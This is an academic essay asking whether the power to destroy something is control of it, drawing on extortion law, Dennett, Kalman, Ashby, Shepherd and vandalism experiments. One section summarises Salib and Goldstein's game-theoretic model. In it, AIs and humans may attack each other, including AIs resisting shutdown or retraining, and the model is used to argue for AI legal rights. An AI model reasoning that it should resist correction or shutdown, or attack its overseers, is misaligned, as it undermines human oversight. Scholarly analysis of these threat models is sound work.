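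American extortion statutes mostly cover threats to other people's property, and a man may lawfully have his own rabbit slaughtered. Sachs compares the case to blackmail, in which someone demands money for not doing something that might have been legal, such as revealing a secret. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Grant Lamond to show that the wrong lies in the person's reason for planning the act. Suppose a man plans to mow his lawn early on Sunday because he has errands in the afternoon. He may warn his neighbours, and even accept money to mow later. But if he plans to mow early only because they hate the noise and may pay him to stop, his warning is a coercive threat.

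Sachs's proposed offence of "extortionate destruction" would cover anyone who, with wrongful intent to obtain someone else's property, threatens to destroy property when doing so "would not substantially benefit the owner". Courts would judge the benefit in context. For example, a rabbit stew is worth something, but not $50,000. The condition protects a developer who wants to replace an old house with flats and offers to sell it to a preservation society instead. It would also protect the piano owner if she needed the floor space and valued it at 150. Burning the piano would then leave her 50 better off, so her neighbour would have good reason to believe her threat without any deposit or device.

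Sachs's offence therefore mainly covers the threats that are hardest to believe, since the people who make them would gain little or nothing by carrying them out. He notes that legal rules can affect whether people believe such threats. For example, Strahilevitz's proposal for owners who want their property destroyed after they die would help to guarantee that even a malicious threat was credible.

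James Lindgren, a scholar of blackmail, thinks such threats can be ordinary bargaining, as when a farmer threatens to destroy his crop unless buyers pay more. Sachs answers that bargainers often deceive each other too, yet the law still punishes fraud. That is a fair reply, but the farmer may not be guilty under Sachs's own definition. If he supplies enough of the market for the threat to matter, he may benefit from destroying part of the crop because doing so may raise the price of the rest.

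An owner can also put pressure on people without destroying anything. In *Spite and extortion*, Katz describes a Brooklyn developer, Walentas, who wanted a rival to sell him a plot of land. Walentas got a permit for a steel sculpture designed to block the windows of the rival's new flats, and told the *New York Times*: "So we torture him a little bit." Katz argues that ownership gives a person authority to decide what use of a thing is worthwhile. Walentas was instead using that authority to decide how to hurt his rival enough to get the land. If Katz is right, control of a thing doesn't give a person the right to use it to control other people, even when it gives them the ability.

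### When each side can destroy the other

McEahly could eat Toby, who could do nothing in return. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider a case in which both sides are dangerous. Under present law, the company that made an AI system owns it and may delete it at will, and Salib and Goldstein cite Strahilevitz on the owner's right to destroy. They ask what would happen if such a system had goals that conflicted with its owner's, could reason strategically, and had moderate power, meaning that people could not reliably control it but it could not be sure of overpowering humanity.

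Their model treats people as one player and AIs as another. Each can attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them, and an attack by AIs is anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are as follows:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
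| **People ignore** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs leave people alone, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Whatever the AIs do, people do better by attacking, and the same is true for the AIs. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

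Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and they derive that order from four assumptions. The first is that a successful attacker gains the resources the loser would have used. The second is that attacking has drawbacks, because it requires weapons, causes collateral damage and risks a counterattack. The third is that it is better to attack than to be attacked. The fourth is that a war where both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

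Each player in this model may be able to destroy the other, yet neither can get the other to do anything. This follows from Schelling's point about assurance. The AIs expect people to shut them down however they behave, so a threat to shut them down for bad behaviour gives them no new reason to behave well. Similarly, the neighbour would have no new reason to pay if he knew the woman would burn the piano whether he paid or not.

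People might try to supply the missing assurance by giving AIs a legal right not to be deleted. In a second version of the model, people partly respect this right but still make the AIs work for them. The AIs now get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so they obey, and people get 3,500. People gain obedience by giving up some of their freedom to destroy the AIs, much as the woman did with her device.

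But the result is fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 in the original game instead of 5,000. People would have to transfer at least 1,000 to the AIs to make obedience worthwhile for them, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since keeping it would leave people worse off. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that trade would make each side more valuable to the other alive than defeated.

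The model's conclusions depend on its payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. If a one-sided attack were worth only 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and peace could last as long as each expected the other to stay peaceful. If mutual attack left both sides with −1,000, the game would be chicken. Then, if one side could make its own attack certain, the other would do better not to fight back, so the power to destroy might get the first side what it wanted. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is the best-known model of such conflicts and the hardest to escape. That makes it a demanding test of their remedy, but those reasons are weak evidence that people and AIs will face its payoffs.

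## Control as steering among several possible states

Some definitions of control, in philosophy and engineering, depend on how many states a person can choose to put a system into. By those definitions, someone who can only burn a piano has very little control of it, because burning puts it into one new state permanently. A pianist has more control, because they can put the piano into thousands of states and return it to silence after each one.

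Dennett defined control in this way in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will. As Gentry (2020) quotes the definition in *Extended Control Systems*, A controls B if and only if A can put B into "whichever of B's normal range of states" A wants. Dennett adds that if A wants B in a state B is capable of, but has no way of putting it there, then "to that extent A does not control B". So a woman who wants to play a waltz on her piano but can only burn it lacks control of it to that extent, though she may control it in other respects.

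"Whichever" has two readings. On the first, A only has to be able to produce the states that A actually wants. A woman who wants nothing from her piano except its destruction would then control it completely, and people could gain control of the weather by learning to want whatever weather they get. On the second, A must be able to produce any state in the range if A came to want it. Dennett's remark in brackets mentions only frustrated desires, which fits the first reading, but the second is surely closer to what people mean by control.

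The word "can" needs similar care. In *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1989) complained that Dennett never made it concrete. McCarthy's own account treats agents as simple machines that send each other signals. One machine can put another into state 7 by time 10 if some sequence of signals on its output lines would do it, even if it never sends that sequence. This is precise, but too broad for a definition of control. It implies that the non-player can play a Chopin ballade, because some sequence of nerve signals to her fingers would produce one. She doesn't know the sequence, so she would fail nearly every time she tried.

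### Whether ash is a normal state of a piano

Dennett's definition does not settle which states are normal. The psychiatrist and cybernetician Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, addressed a similar problem with the example of a mouse trying to escape from a cat. The mouse can be in various postures and at various temperatures, have two ears or one, or be in four separate pieces. Ashby counts all of these as states of the mouse, but restricts the words "living mouse" to some of them, based on "what is practical and convenient". A piano owner could draw a similar line, with *in tune*, *out of tune*, *silent* and *in the next room* on one side and *ash* on the other.

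If a piano's normal range of states excludes ash, then on Dennett's definition being able to burn the piano adds nothing to a person's control of it, and a pianist with a fireproof piano has no less control. If the range includes ash, being able to burn the piano lets a person put it into only one of its many states, and the pianist with the fireproof piano falls slightly short of complete control. In both cases, being able to burn the piano is not enough for control, so the ability account fails on this definition.

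For some things, destruction is clearly part of the normal range. A firework is made to explode, so someone who could do everything with one except set it off could not use it for its purpose. What counts as normal therefore depends on what people use a thing for. A scrap dealer with forty unsaleable upright pianos might reasonably count burning them as normal.

### Holding a quantity steady

Engineers often begin with a quantity instead of an object. Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* quotes an engineering textbook that describes a control system as connected components that can achieve a desired response "in the face of external disturbances". The household thermostat is the usual example. It measures a room's temperature and compares it with the value on the dial. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. If someone opens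 a window and the temperature falls, the heating comes on again. Engineers call this feedback, because the result of each action affects the next one.

In a 2022 essay on control, tsvibt tried several definitions and found all of them unsatisfactory. One, which is close to the ability account, was that control is when one element modifies the state of another. A reader replied that control is what a thermostat does, which is to keep something measurable close to a reference value (the setting on the dial) despite influences that would change it. The reader added that an avalanche can destroy a village without controlling it, since it would not change course if the village were somewhere else. tsvibt accepted this as a notion of control but thought it did not explain what determines the direction in which a mind pushes the world.

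Unlike the avalanche, the woman who burns her piano adjusts what she does until it is alight. If the wind blows out her match, she strikes another, and if the wood is damp, she fetches paraffin. She therefore controls the outcome. Once the fire has taken hold, it burns without her help. Winning uses "ballistic" for machines such as electric fans, which run through a fixed sequence with no internal control, and the fire is now much the same.

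Winning, who is mainly concerned with biology, also discusses Donald MacKay's test, under which a control signal shapes an output while supplying only part of the energy for it. A match used to burn a piano easily passes this test, because most of the heat comes from the piano. But Winning adds that there must be a systematic relation between the condition a controller detects and the effect it has. A thermostat meets this requirement because it heats a room only when the room is cold. The fire doesn't, because it turns the piano to ash whether or not the piano was in tune.

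The destroyer has a better argument. Ashby imagines choosing between two heated water-baths by looking at a day's temperature records. He picks the bath whose record is so flat that he cannot tell from it what disturbances occurred that day. By this standard, a burnt piano does very well, because its loudness stays at zero whatever the weather and whoever visits. That would suit a neighbour who wants permanent silence. A thermostat is less reliable because, as Ashby notes, it gets no information about a cold flask until the water has begun to cool.

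So burning the piano does regulate its loudness if someone wants that loudness to be zero. But Ashby distinguishes regulation from control. A regulator holds a quantity at a target, while the person in control chooses the target, and the regulator must deliver whichever one she picks. Someone who turns the dial from 18 degrees to 22 controls the temperature through the thermostat, much as Gentry's photographer controls a lens through the camera's autofocus. A burnt piano can only be silent, even if the neighbour later wants the music back.

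### Driving a system to zero

The mathematical theory of control makes a similar distinction between bringing a system to one particular state and bringing it to any state. Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, calls a state controllable if some control signal takes the system from that state to zero in a finite time. If this is true of every state, the system is completely controllable. Zero is a label for the equilibrium the engineer wants, such as an aircraft flying level, and need not mean that anything is off or broken. Gilbert (1963) quotes another definition by Kalman, which requires that some control action can take the system from any initial state to any desired state.

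The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose two numbers, *p* and *q*, describe an electronic piano. *p* is how many semitones up or down the player has transposed it, and *q* is the strength of an echo from an earlier chord, which always dies away within one step. At each step the player chooses a number *u* to add to the transposition:

- new *p* = *p* + *u*
- new *q* = 0

In matrix form, the new state is A times the old state plus B times *u*, where A = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and B = (1, 0). If the piano is at (5, 3), the player can bring it to (0, 0) in one step by choosing *u* = −5, and she can do the same from any other state by choosing *u* = −*p*. But she can reach only states whose second number is 0, because nothing she does affects the echo. From (0, 0), for example, she can reach (7, 0) but never (7, 3).

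*Controllability and Observability*, a textbook chapter from Rutgers University, gives the standard test for the more demanding property. The test is to place B beside AB (and further such columns if the system has more than two dimensions) and find the rank of the resulting matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which inputs can push the state. By the chapter's theorem, a discrete-time system is controllable if and only if this matrix has full rank. Here AB is (1, 0), the same as B, so [B, AB] has rank 1 instead of the required 2, and the player can't steer the system even though she can zero it.

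Kalman avoids this discrepancy by assuming that A has an inverse, which means that no two different states become identical when the system runs without input. In the example, A erases the echo, which makes zeroing so easy. The assumption always holds for a discrete-time model made by sampling a continuous-time system with constant coefficients, dx/dt = Fx + du. Without input, such a system goes from x to e^(TF)x in time T, and inputs add some amount c. To bring x to zero, c must equal −e^(TF)x. Since e^(TF) has an inverse, −e^(TF)x takes every possible value as x varies over all states. So if the inputs can bring every starting state to zero, they can produce every value of c, and therefore reach every state from zero.

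One of Kalman's examples has two identical units in parallel with a single input, like two rooms that lose heat at the same rate and share one heating dial. Turning the dial cannot change the difference between their temperatures. If the rooms start at the same temperature, the dial cannot make one warmer than the other. If they start at different temperatures, it cannot bring both exactly to zero in a finite time. The system therefore fails both definitions.

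The ability to reach states from zero is now called reachability. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, describes it as concerning the states "accessible from the origin". Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, lists reachability and controllability as separate properties when discussing systems whose coefficients change over time.

The electronic piano shows that you may be able to bring something to one state from anywhere without being able to bring it to any other state you choose. But it is a poor model of a fire, because the player can leave zero whenever she likes. In a linear model where the input has any effect, changing the input always changes the next state, so no state can trap the system. A better model of burning has an irreversible state, which the piano can enter from any other state and never leave. In that model, nobody can take the piano from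 every state to every other, because ash cannot be turned back into a piano. This is a good reason to leave ash out of the normal range when applying the stricter definition, because otherwise nobody would have complete control of anything breakable.

### Having enough responses

A piano's wooden soundboard swells in damp air, which raises the pitch, and shrinks in dry air, which lowers it. Suppose an owner can add moisture to the air around the piano, remove some, or do nothing. She can also burn the piano. In a simplified version, the results are as follows:

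| Weather | Add moisture | Do nothing | Remove moisture | Burn the piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | In tune | Flat | Very flat | Ash |
| Normal | Sharp | In tune | Flat | Ash |
| Damp | Very sharp | Sharp | In tune | Ash |

If she always does nothing, the three kinds of weather produce three different pitches. If she can also add moisture, she can reduce these to two, *in tune* and *sharp*. To keep the piano in tune all year, she needs all three moisture settings. More generally, by Ashby's law of requisite variety, the number of different outcomes cannot be less than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. If variety is measured as the logarithm of these numbers, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article on Principia Cybernetica Web, also subtracts a constant for passive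 buffering, such as a well-sealed room that evens out the weather before the owner does anything.

The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. This is true of the three moisture columns but not of the column for burning, where every entry is *ash*. Ashby set aside tables with repeated outcomes in a column because they make the game too easy, since the player may not have to vary her move. If she burns the piano, she doesn't even need to know what the weather is. The law therefore helps to explain why destruction requires so little of a person. Burning a piano takes one response, while keeping it in tune takes at least as many as there are kinds of weather.

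Even the owner with three moisture settings has limited control of the pitch. She can keep the piano in tune in any weather, but she cannot keep it sharp in a dry spell, when the highest pitch she can get is the correct one. Ashby describes a game in which a player can force any of three outcomes whatever his opponent does, and calls this "complete control of the outcome". In another game, the player can always force outcome *a* but can never get outcome *c*. Similarly, someone who can only burn her piano or leave it alone can always get ash, but she cannot get an in-tune piano in dry weather.

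Ashby applied the law to dictators, arguing that Hitler's power of regulation over Germany was "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people often said his control was total. This usefully corrects the idea that someone who can have anybody killed thereby controls a country, but it is too strong. On Ashby's own account, a person can control an outcome by setting targets for a good regulator, without dealing with the disturbances himself. A dictator has officials to deal with them, and their responses add to his own, at least as long as they pursue the targets he sets.

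### Grading the owner who can only burn

Kearns calls the three measures of control over an object effectiveness, fineness and extent. An owner who can only burn her piano has effective control but little fineness, because she can choose the day of the fire but not how far it spreads once it has taken hold.

Extent, the number of facts about the piano that are up to her, is hard to grade because a fire settles so many of them. After a fire, the piano will not be in the hall tomorrow, nobody will play it at Christmas, and her sister will not inherit it. On Kearns's view, an agent controls a state of affairs to the degree that her desires and intentions make it probable, provided they also cause it, and not by a fluke. An owner who wants all these outcomes therefore controls all of them, so the extent of her control seems large.

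However, she cannot settle these matters separately. She cannot clear the hall and still leave the piano to her sister, just as the person with one dial cannot warm one room without warming the other. Extent measures control better if it counts only the facts that someone can settle separately, and by that count the extent of her control is tiny. Kearns lists how to measure degrees of control among the open questions.

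### How many states are enough

A person with a working light switch controls the lamp, even though the switch has only two positions. The woman with the matches also has two options, since she can leave the piano as it is or burn it. If two states are enough for control of a lamp, it may seem unfair to require thousands for control of a piano.

Two states are enough for the lamp because an ordinary lamp has only two that matter. Someone who can produce both can produce its whole normal range, so she controls it completely by Dennett's definition. Two responses can also be enough to deal with a disturbance when it can take only two forms. In one of Ashby's exercises, the back of a car skids to the left or the right, and the driver can steer left or right.

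A piano has far more states than the lamp. Counting only whether each of its 88 keys is up or down, there are 2^88 combinations, or about 3 × 10^26. Ashby usually measures variety by logarithms, and to base 2 the lamp has a variety of 1 and the keyboard 88. No pianist can play all those combinations, but even a beginner can play any single note and stop it. An owner who can only burn the piano has one yes-or-no choice, as the person with the lamp does, but that choice is a very small share of what a piano can do.

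One weakness of counting states is that the same thing can be described more or less finely. Ash in an urn and ash on the lawn are different states, and the owner could arrange the ash in any number of patterns. She could also burn the piano on any of the next thousand days, and each date would give the piano a different history. So we should count only the differences that matter to someone. The pattern of the ash probably doesn't matter, but the date of the fire may, for example if she has promised the piano for a wedding in June. Being able to choose the date then gives her a little more control than counting only two states suggests.

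There is therefore no minimum number of possible states that applies to every object, unless control requires being able to do otherwise, in which case there must be at least two. Kearns leaves open whether it does. A defender of the ability account can fairly say that the owner with the matches has some control of her piano. But being able to burn the piano isn't enough for control of it without qualification, as the account implies, because burning is such a small part of what a piano can do.

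The comparison with the lamp also depends on the owner being able to switch it back on. Suppose the switch breaks so that it can turn the lamp off once but never on again. Until she presses it, the owner can still decide whether and when to turn the lamp off, but she has no other control over the light.

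## What the destroyer intends, understands and feels

Counting the states a person can produce leaves out what goes on in her mind. A woman with a piano and matches may burn the piano according to a plan, by accident, in a rage, or without knowing what is inside it, and she could produce much the same range of states each time. Anyone who thinks she controls the piano in only some of these cases must be relying on her intention, her understanding or, less plausibly, her feelings about what she is doing.

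### Fitting the fire to the plan

Shepherd bases his account of control on intentions. An intention contains a plan, which may be as simple as *burn the piano* or specify the day, the place and the amount of paraffin. A person exercises control when her behaviour fits that plan, and the closer the fit, the more control she exercises. The intention also has to produce the behaviour in the right way, which rules out cases of deviant causation such as the fumbled match.

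By this standard, someone who deliberately burns her piano exercises about as much control as anyone can, because she planned to turn it into ash and did. Shepherd's account doesn't require the thing she acts on to survive. Someone who thinks control requires intention as well as ability, but nothing more, can therefore accept that destroying a thing is sometimes a complete exercise of control over it.

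The fit matters more when the plan is detailed. Suppose the woman wants to burn the piano on her patio without marking the flagstones. In one version, she pours a can of petrol over it and throws in a match. Flames spread across the patio, but a cloudburst puts them out after the piano has burned and before the stones are marked. In another, she builds the fire on a bed of sand and keeps a hose running, but an ember lands beyond the sand and leaves a small scorch mark. She gets exactly what she wanted only in the first version, yet she surely exercises more control in the second. Shepherd makes a similar point about a basketball player, Becky, who intends to put the ball through the hoop without touching the rim. One shot hits the rim and goes in off a lucky bounce, while a better shot rolls out. He denies that the lucky basket shows more control, because reaching a goal should not by itself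 affect how much control we attribute to her.

A destroyer can have a very detailed plan. Lévy-Leboyer's collection *Vandalism* (1984) includes a photograph of an assemblage that the French artist Arman made from the parts of a grand piano. He presumably cared where each part went, so his behaviour had to fit a much more detailed plan than if he had only wanted the piano gone.

Shepherd also tries to say what "the right way" is. Many philosophers have attempted this, because an account of control that excludes accidents without saying what makes something an accident doesn't explain much. He requires that the result fall within the range the person would normally achieve across many varied circumstances, and that it come about by the route that normally produces her successes. He tests this on Donald Davidson's example of a man who shoots at his enemy and misses, but frightens a herd of pigs,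 which tramples the enemy to death. The man intended the death and caused it, but if he tried a hundred times, pigs would hardly ever kill the enemy. Similarly, a woman might throw a match at her piano, miss, and startle a cat that knocks a lamp onto the keys.

The hundred attempts are hypothetical, so it doesn't matter that few people burn more than one piano. A harder case is a woman whose hands shake whenever she resolves to burn the piano, and always drop the match through the open lid. Her intention normally leads to the fire in this way, so her accident appears to count as control. Shepherd's best reply is probably to vary the circumstances further. If the lid were closed or she stood a step to the left, the match would land on the carpet, whereas a woman in control would open the lid or move. Shepherd's lucky batter, who hit his home run with his eyes shut, also lacked this readiness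 to adjust.

On Shepherd's account, the woman who drops the match had control of the piano but did not exercise it, because only exercising control requires an intention. The ability account is only about having control, so its one necessary change is to require *reliable* ability. This change matters for his darts player, who can hit the bullseye but usually misses. It makes almost no difference for someone with a dry piano and a full box of matches, who can burn the piano reliably.

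### The rage and what would have stopped it

The woman who burns her piano in a rage intends to burn it, and may do it very efficiently, but she lacks some control over her other intentions. Shepherd calls a person's success rate *hot* control when she has some desire, urge or fear that tends to undermine what she intends, and *cold* control when she has none. His example is Nic, who makes 91 per cent of his free throws but misses the one that would have saved the game. Nic needed to calm his nerves. Wanting it more would not have helped, because he was already trying as hard as he could.

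Suppose the woman agrees on Monday to sell the piano on Saturday, and loses her temper on Thursday. In a calm week she would keep the piano intact until Saturday almost every time, so her cold control for that aim is excellent. In a rage she might manage it one time in ten. Her rage does not make her less able to burn the piano, and the ability account covers only what she can do to the piano, so it does not capture her loss of control.

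Shepherd also thinks that people can control which intentions they form, by setting out to decide what to do and then deliberating. A woman in a rage skips this step. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza propose a test that is relevant to her case. They say a person has guidance control when she guides what actually happens, and regulative control when she could also have guided events differently. In their example, Sally steers a car with dual controls to the right. Her instructor lets her, but would have made the car go right if she had tried anything else. Sally therefore has guidance control of the car but not regulative control.

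Similarly, suppose the piano owner's sister is waiting in the hall with matches, determined to burn the piano if the owner loses her nerve. The owner burns it herself, and the sister does nothing. The owner has guidance control of the burning, but no regulative control over whether the piano burns. Fischer's phrase "genuinely open alternatives" describes regulative control. He and Ravizza argue that moral responsibility requires only guidance control, so a person can be fully responsible for destroying something she couldn't have saved.

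Guidance control requires that the process leading a person to act be her own and respond to reasons. She must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, so if she would see an offer of £5,000 as a reason to spare the piano, she should see £10,000 as one too. Fischer and Ravizza set a weaker requirement for acting on reasons. There need only be some possible situation in which the same process would lead her to act on a good reason to do otherwise.

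Whether she has guidance control during the rage depends on what "cannot stop" means. If she would have carried on even with a child asleep under the piano, her rage responds to no reason and she lacks guidance control. But she might have stopped for the child, though not for £5,000 or for the thought of how she would feel the next day. If she still recognises these as reasons, Fischer and Ravizza count her rage as responsive enough for guidance control, because they hold that a process that can react to one reason can react to any.

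That last claim is hard to believe. Alfred Mele objected to it with the case of a man so afraid of going outdoors that he would not go next door for his daughter's wedding, although he would run out if his house were on fire. His willingness to flee a fire hardly shows that he could have gone to the wedding. Similarly, a woman who would have stopped for a child may have been unable to stop for money. Her control over the burning seems to have gone only as far as her responsiveness did, which makes it a matter of degree.

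Fischer and Ravizza are concerned with moral responsibility, which may require a different standard from control of an object. Someone in a blind rage can still swing an axe accurately. If the question is only who decides what state the piano is in, she does. The fuller account sometimes confuses this question with whether she is in control of herself.

### What she does not know

Shepherd does not list understanding as a condition of control, but ignorance can lower a person's success rate. Suppose the woman whose savings are in the piano had wanted to burn her savings. Believing they were in a biscuit tin, she would have found the tin empty and given up. Because she would nearly always have failed, she has hardly any control of the savings for the purpose of burning them, even though she is about to burn them unknowingly. The ability account implies that she controls this money. Shepherd's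 account avoids that odd result without a separate rule about knowledge.

Shepherd's account is less helpful about what she actually wanted, to burn the piano and keep her savings. If we imagine a hundred occasions on which the savings might be anywhere, she succeeds on nearly all of them. If the savings are always in the piano, she fails every time. Shepherd says a set of circumstances is well selected when it gives "an interesting measure" of control, and both of these sets do. The first measures her general ability to burn pianos without losing money, and the second measures her chances on the day, given where the savings were.

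James Howells, a computer engineer from Newport in Wales, made a real mistake of this kind. According to Mishcon de Reya's *An expensive case of mislaid keys*, Howells said he had mined 8,000 bitcoins in 2009 and that nobody could access them without a private key (a secret code) on his laptop's hard drive. He later removed the drive and put it in a drawer. In August 2013, while clearing out his home office, he mistook it for a different device and asked his partner to take it to the local landfill. Other accounts say his partner made the mistake.

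A bitcoin then cost a little over $100, so the drive already held the key to roughly a million dollars. By the time Judge Keyser gave judgment in *Howells v Newport City Council* in January 2025, Howells valued the coins at more than £600 million, or about £75,000 each.

His mistake differs from the piano owner's. She did not know what was in the piano she was burning, while he knew what was on his drive but did not realize he was throwing that drive away. With either kind of ignorance, a person can control an object without controlling the outcome. The object in his hand went exactly where he wanted it to go. He also controlled the coins until that day, because he could have found the key if he had set out to spend them. The piano owner could not have found her savings even if she had looked for them.

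The council owned the landfill and would not let him dig. *Bitcoin buried in Newport landfill* lists the council's environmental reasons, including methane, asbestos and toxic leachate, and says Howells offered 30 per cent of the proceeds to the council and the people of Newport. Dobson explains in the *Law Gazette* that Howells asked the court to declare that he owned the drive and everything on it, and to order the council to hand it over or let his experts excavate. Failing that, he wanted compensation equal to the value of the coins. Keyser dismissed the claim without a trial because he thought it had no realistic prospect of succeeding, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court dismisses claim against council over hard drive*. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal refused Howells permission to appeal.

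The judge held that the council had become the owner of the drive and, in the words of 11KBW's *Council not liable for value of bitcoin*, "lawfully controlled access to it". The council controls little beyond that access. It can stop anyone from spending the coins with that key by keeping the drive in the ground, but it can't spend them itself. If the power to put the coins out of use for good were control of them, Newport would control more than £600 million of bitcoin, which is implausible. Howells has told the council exactly what is on the drive, but understanding gives a person control only if she also has some way of acting on it.

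### How much a regulator has to know

People often cite a theorem that Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant published in 1970 as proof that control requires understanding. Their paper is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but the result is narrower than the title, and the example of the piano owner who adjusts the humidity shows why.

The theorem involves a system (here, the weather), a regulator that responds to it (the owner), and an outcome that depends on both (the condition of the piano). Conant and Ashby count a regulator as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. If the weather is equally likely to be dry, normal or damp and the owner does nothing, the piano is equally likely to be flat, in tune or sharp, and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the outcome is always the same, the entropy is zero.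 According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators always responds the same way to the same state of the system.

The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in dry weather the owner sometimes adds moisture and sometimes does nothing, and that these responses produce different pitches. One of the two pitches is at least as common as the other over the whole year. If she always chose the response that produces it, the pitch would become more predictable, so she was not among the best regulators.
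2. Suppose instead that the two responses produce the same pitch. Then switching between them achieves nothing, and a simpler regulator would stick to one.

The simplest of the best regulators has a fixed rule that assigns a response to each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model. An owner who keeps her piano in tune, for example, uses a different moisture setting for each kind of weather. "Model" is a reasonable word for the rule because someone who saw only a diary of her responses could work out what the weather had been.

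But an owner who burns the piano whatever the weather also has a fixed rule. The outcome is always ash, so its entropy is zero, and she satisfies the theorem as well as the careful owner does. A reader could learn nothing about the weather from her diary, and the law of requisite variety also implies that she does not need to know it. The theorem therefore requires a rule to reflect the system's condition only when different conditions call for different responses, so it does not show that every good regulator must understand its system.

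It also concerns only the best possible regulators, so a decent one may work without any such rule. It doesn't require the regulator to contain anything like a picture of the system, and a printed card with three instructions would do. Entropy measures how predictable an outcome is, regardless of whether anybody wants it, so a piano that is always a semitone flat scores as well as one that is always in tune.

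### Drivers who know nothing about engines

Most drivers control their cars without knowing how an engine works, so control doesn't require that kind of understanding. But drivers do meet Neil Levy's weaker condition, that the agent must know that a state of affairs is sensitive to her actions and how. A driver knows that the car goes faster when she presses the right-hand pedal, and she doesn't need to know why, because the engineers who designed the car understood the mechanism.

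She does need to know more when something she cares about depends on it. Suppose she fills the tank of a petrol car with diesel, thinking that it makes no difference. She controls exactly how much goes in, but she does not control what happens to the engine. The woman who burned her savings was in a similar position. She understood fire and pianos well enough, and knowing how the factory had made the strings would not have helped her, but she didn't know that her savings were inside the piano.

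Unusual circumstances also expose gaps in a driver's understanding. A person who doesn't know how a skidding car responds may drive as well as anyone on a dry road but steer the wrong way on ice. Shepherd would say that she has good *narrow* control, which he measures by keeping everything outside her the same, but poor *wide* control, which he measures by varying those things. He illustrates the difference with an amateur darts player who is good only in his own pub with his own darts and a professional who can play anywhere.

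To control an outcome, a person must know how their actions affect that particular outcome in the kinds of circumstances that are likely to come up. If control required more than this, nobody would have control of a car or a piano.

### The pleasure of breaking glass

People who break things often say that it was fun. A defender of the ability account might take this as a sign that they enjoy their control over the thing. In the most thorough work on the question, *An Aesthetic Theory of School Vandalism*, the psychologists Allen and Greenberger (1977) propose that breaking something is enjoyable for the same reasons that art is, including complexity, novelty and surprise. They also ask whether destruction is creative in that it is a way of "altering (and thereby controlling)" part of one's surroundings. They assume the ability account in the bracketed words, but leave the question to future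 research.

In one experiment, 37 adults watched a film in which a metal weight struck four panes of glass. The first three panes broke on impact. Nineteen viewers saw the fourth break on impact too. The other 18 saw the weight hit a pane twice without breaking it, because the experimenters had spliced in footage of bulletproof glass, and then saw the same final breakage. These 18 rated their enjoyment of the fourth pane at an average of 11.27 on a 20-centimetre scale, compared with 6.77 for the others. The two groups' ratings did not differ for the first three panes. Allen and Greenberger's *Enjoyment of destruction*, which reports the experiment, attributes the difference to uncertainty about when the glass would break.

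Viewers of a film enjoyed it more when a weight needed three attempts to break the glass than when it needed one. If the pleasure of destruction were pleasure in control, one might expect the opposite, because a weight that needs three attempts has less power over the glass. But the viewers controlled nothing, so this is only weak evidence about people who do the breaking themselves. A person who breaks a pane after several attempts may well feel more powerful than one who breaks it at the first.

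In another experiment, which came closer to real destruction, Allen and Greenberger told 42 students that they would each get to smash the pane they most wanted to break, and scattered broken glass on the floor to make this believable. After watching five panes break on film, the students generally preferred those that had broken in a more complex way. The experimenters then stopped the session for safety reasons before anyone broke anything. Another 20 people rated the complexity of the breaking and of the remains separately, and only the ratings of the breaking put the panes in the same order as the students' wish to break them. If control of a thing means deciding what state it is in, this result fits poorly with the idea that people break things for the sake of control, since the students seem to have cared more about the process than the resulting state.

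What remained mattered more in an experiment with a nine-pane window from which Allen and Greenberger had removed two panes at opposite corners. They asked 27 people which of the other seven panes the experimenter should break. Seventeen chose the middle one, which completed a diagonal, when about four would have by chance. Of those seventeen, eleven then chose one of the remaining corners. People seem to have been steering towards a pattern, which would mean that destruction sometimes involves choosing among several outcomes. But the middle of a window is also a natural target, and a comparison with an undamaged window would help to separate these explanations.

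The interviews are the best evidence about people who had really destroyed something. Thirty male students rated their most damaging act of the past five years. Their enjoyment correlated with how complex the breaking was (0.51) and more strongly with how much effort it took (0.60). One man had smashed a locker at his school and for three years afterwards thought proudly, as he walked past, "there's my little destruction to this brand new school". That sounds like a feeling of power over the place, or at least of having left a mark on it. But the memories were up to five years old, and someone who remembers enjoying himself may exaggerate everything else.

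### Feeling in control

In a later chapter, *Aesthetic Theory, Perceived Control, and Social Identity*, Allen and Greenberger (1980) went further and argued that destroying things can raise people's sense of personal control. They thought that pleasure and perceived control increase each other, so someone who enjoys breaking a window feels more effective, and feeling more effective adds to the enjoyment.

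If they are right, the destroyer feels in control, but that is a poor reason for thinking that she is. *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* describes an experiment in which believing in precognition, the supposed ability to foresee the future, made people feel more in control. The belief gives nobody any actual control over events. *Sense of control buffers against stress* notes, however, that people's subjective experience often predicts their well-being better than objective classifications of their circumstances do. A woman might therefore feel much better after burning her piano, which would benefit her whether or not it was evidence of control.

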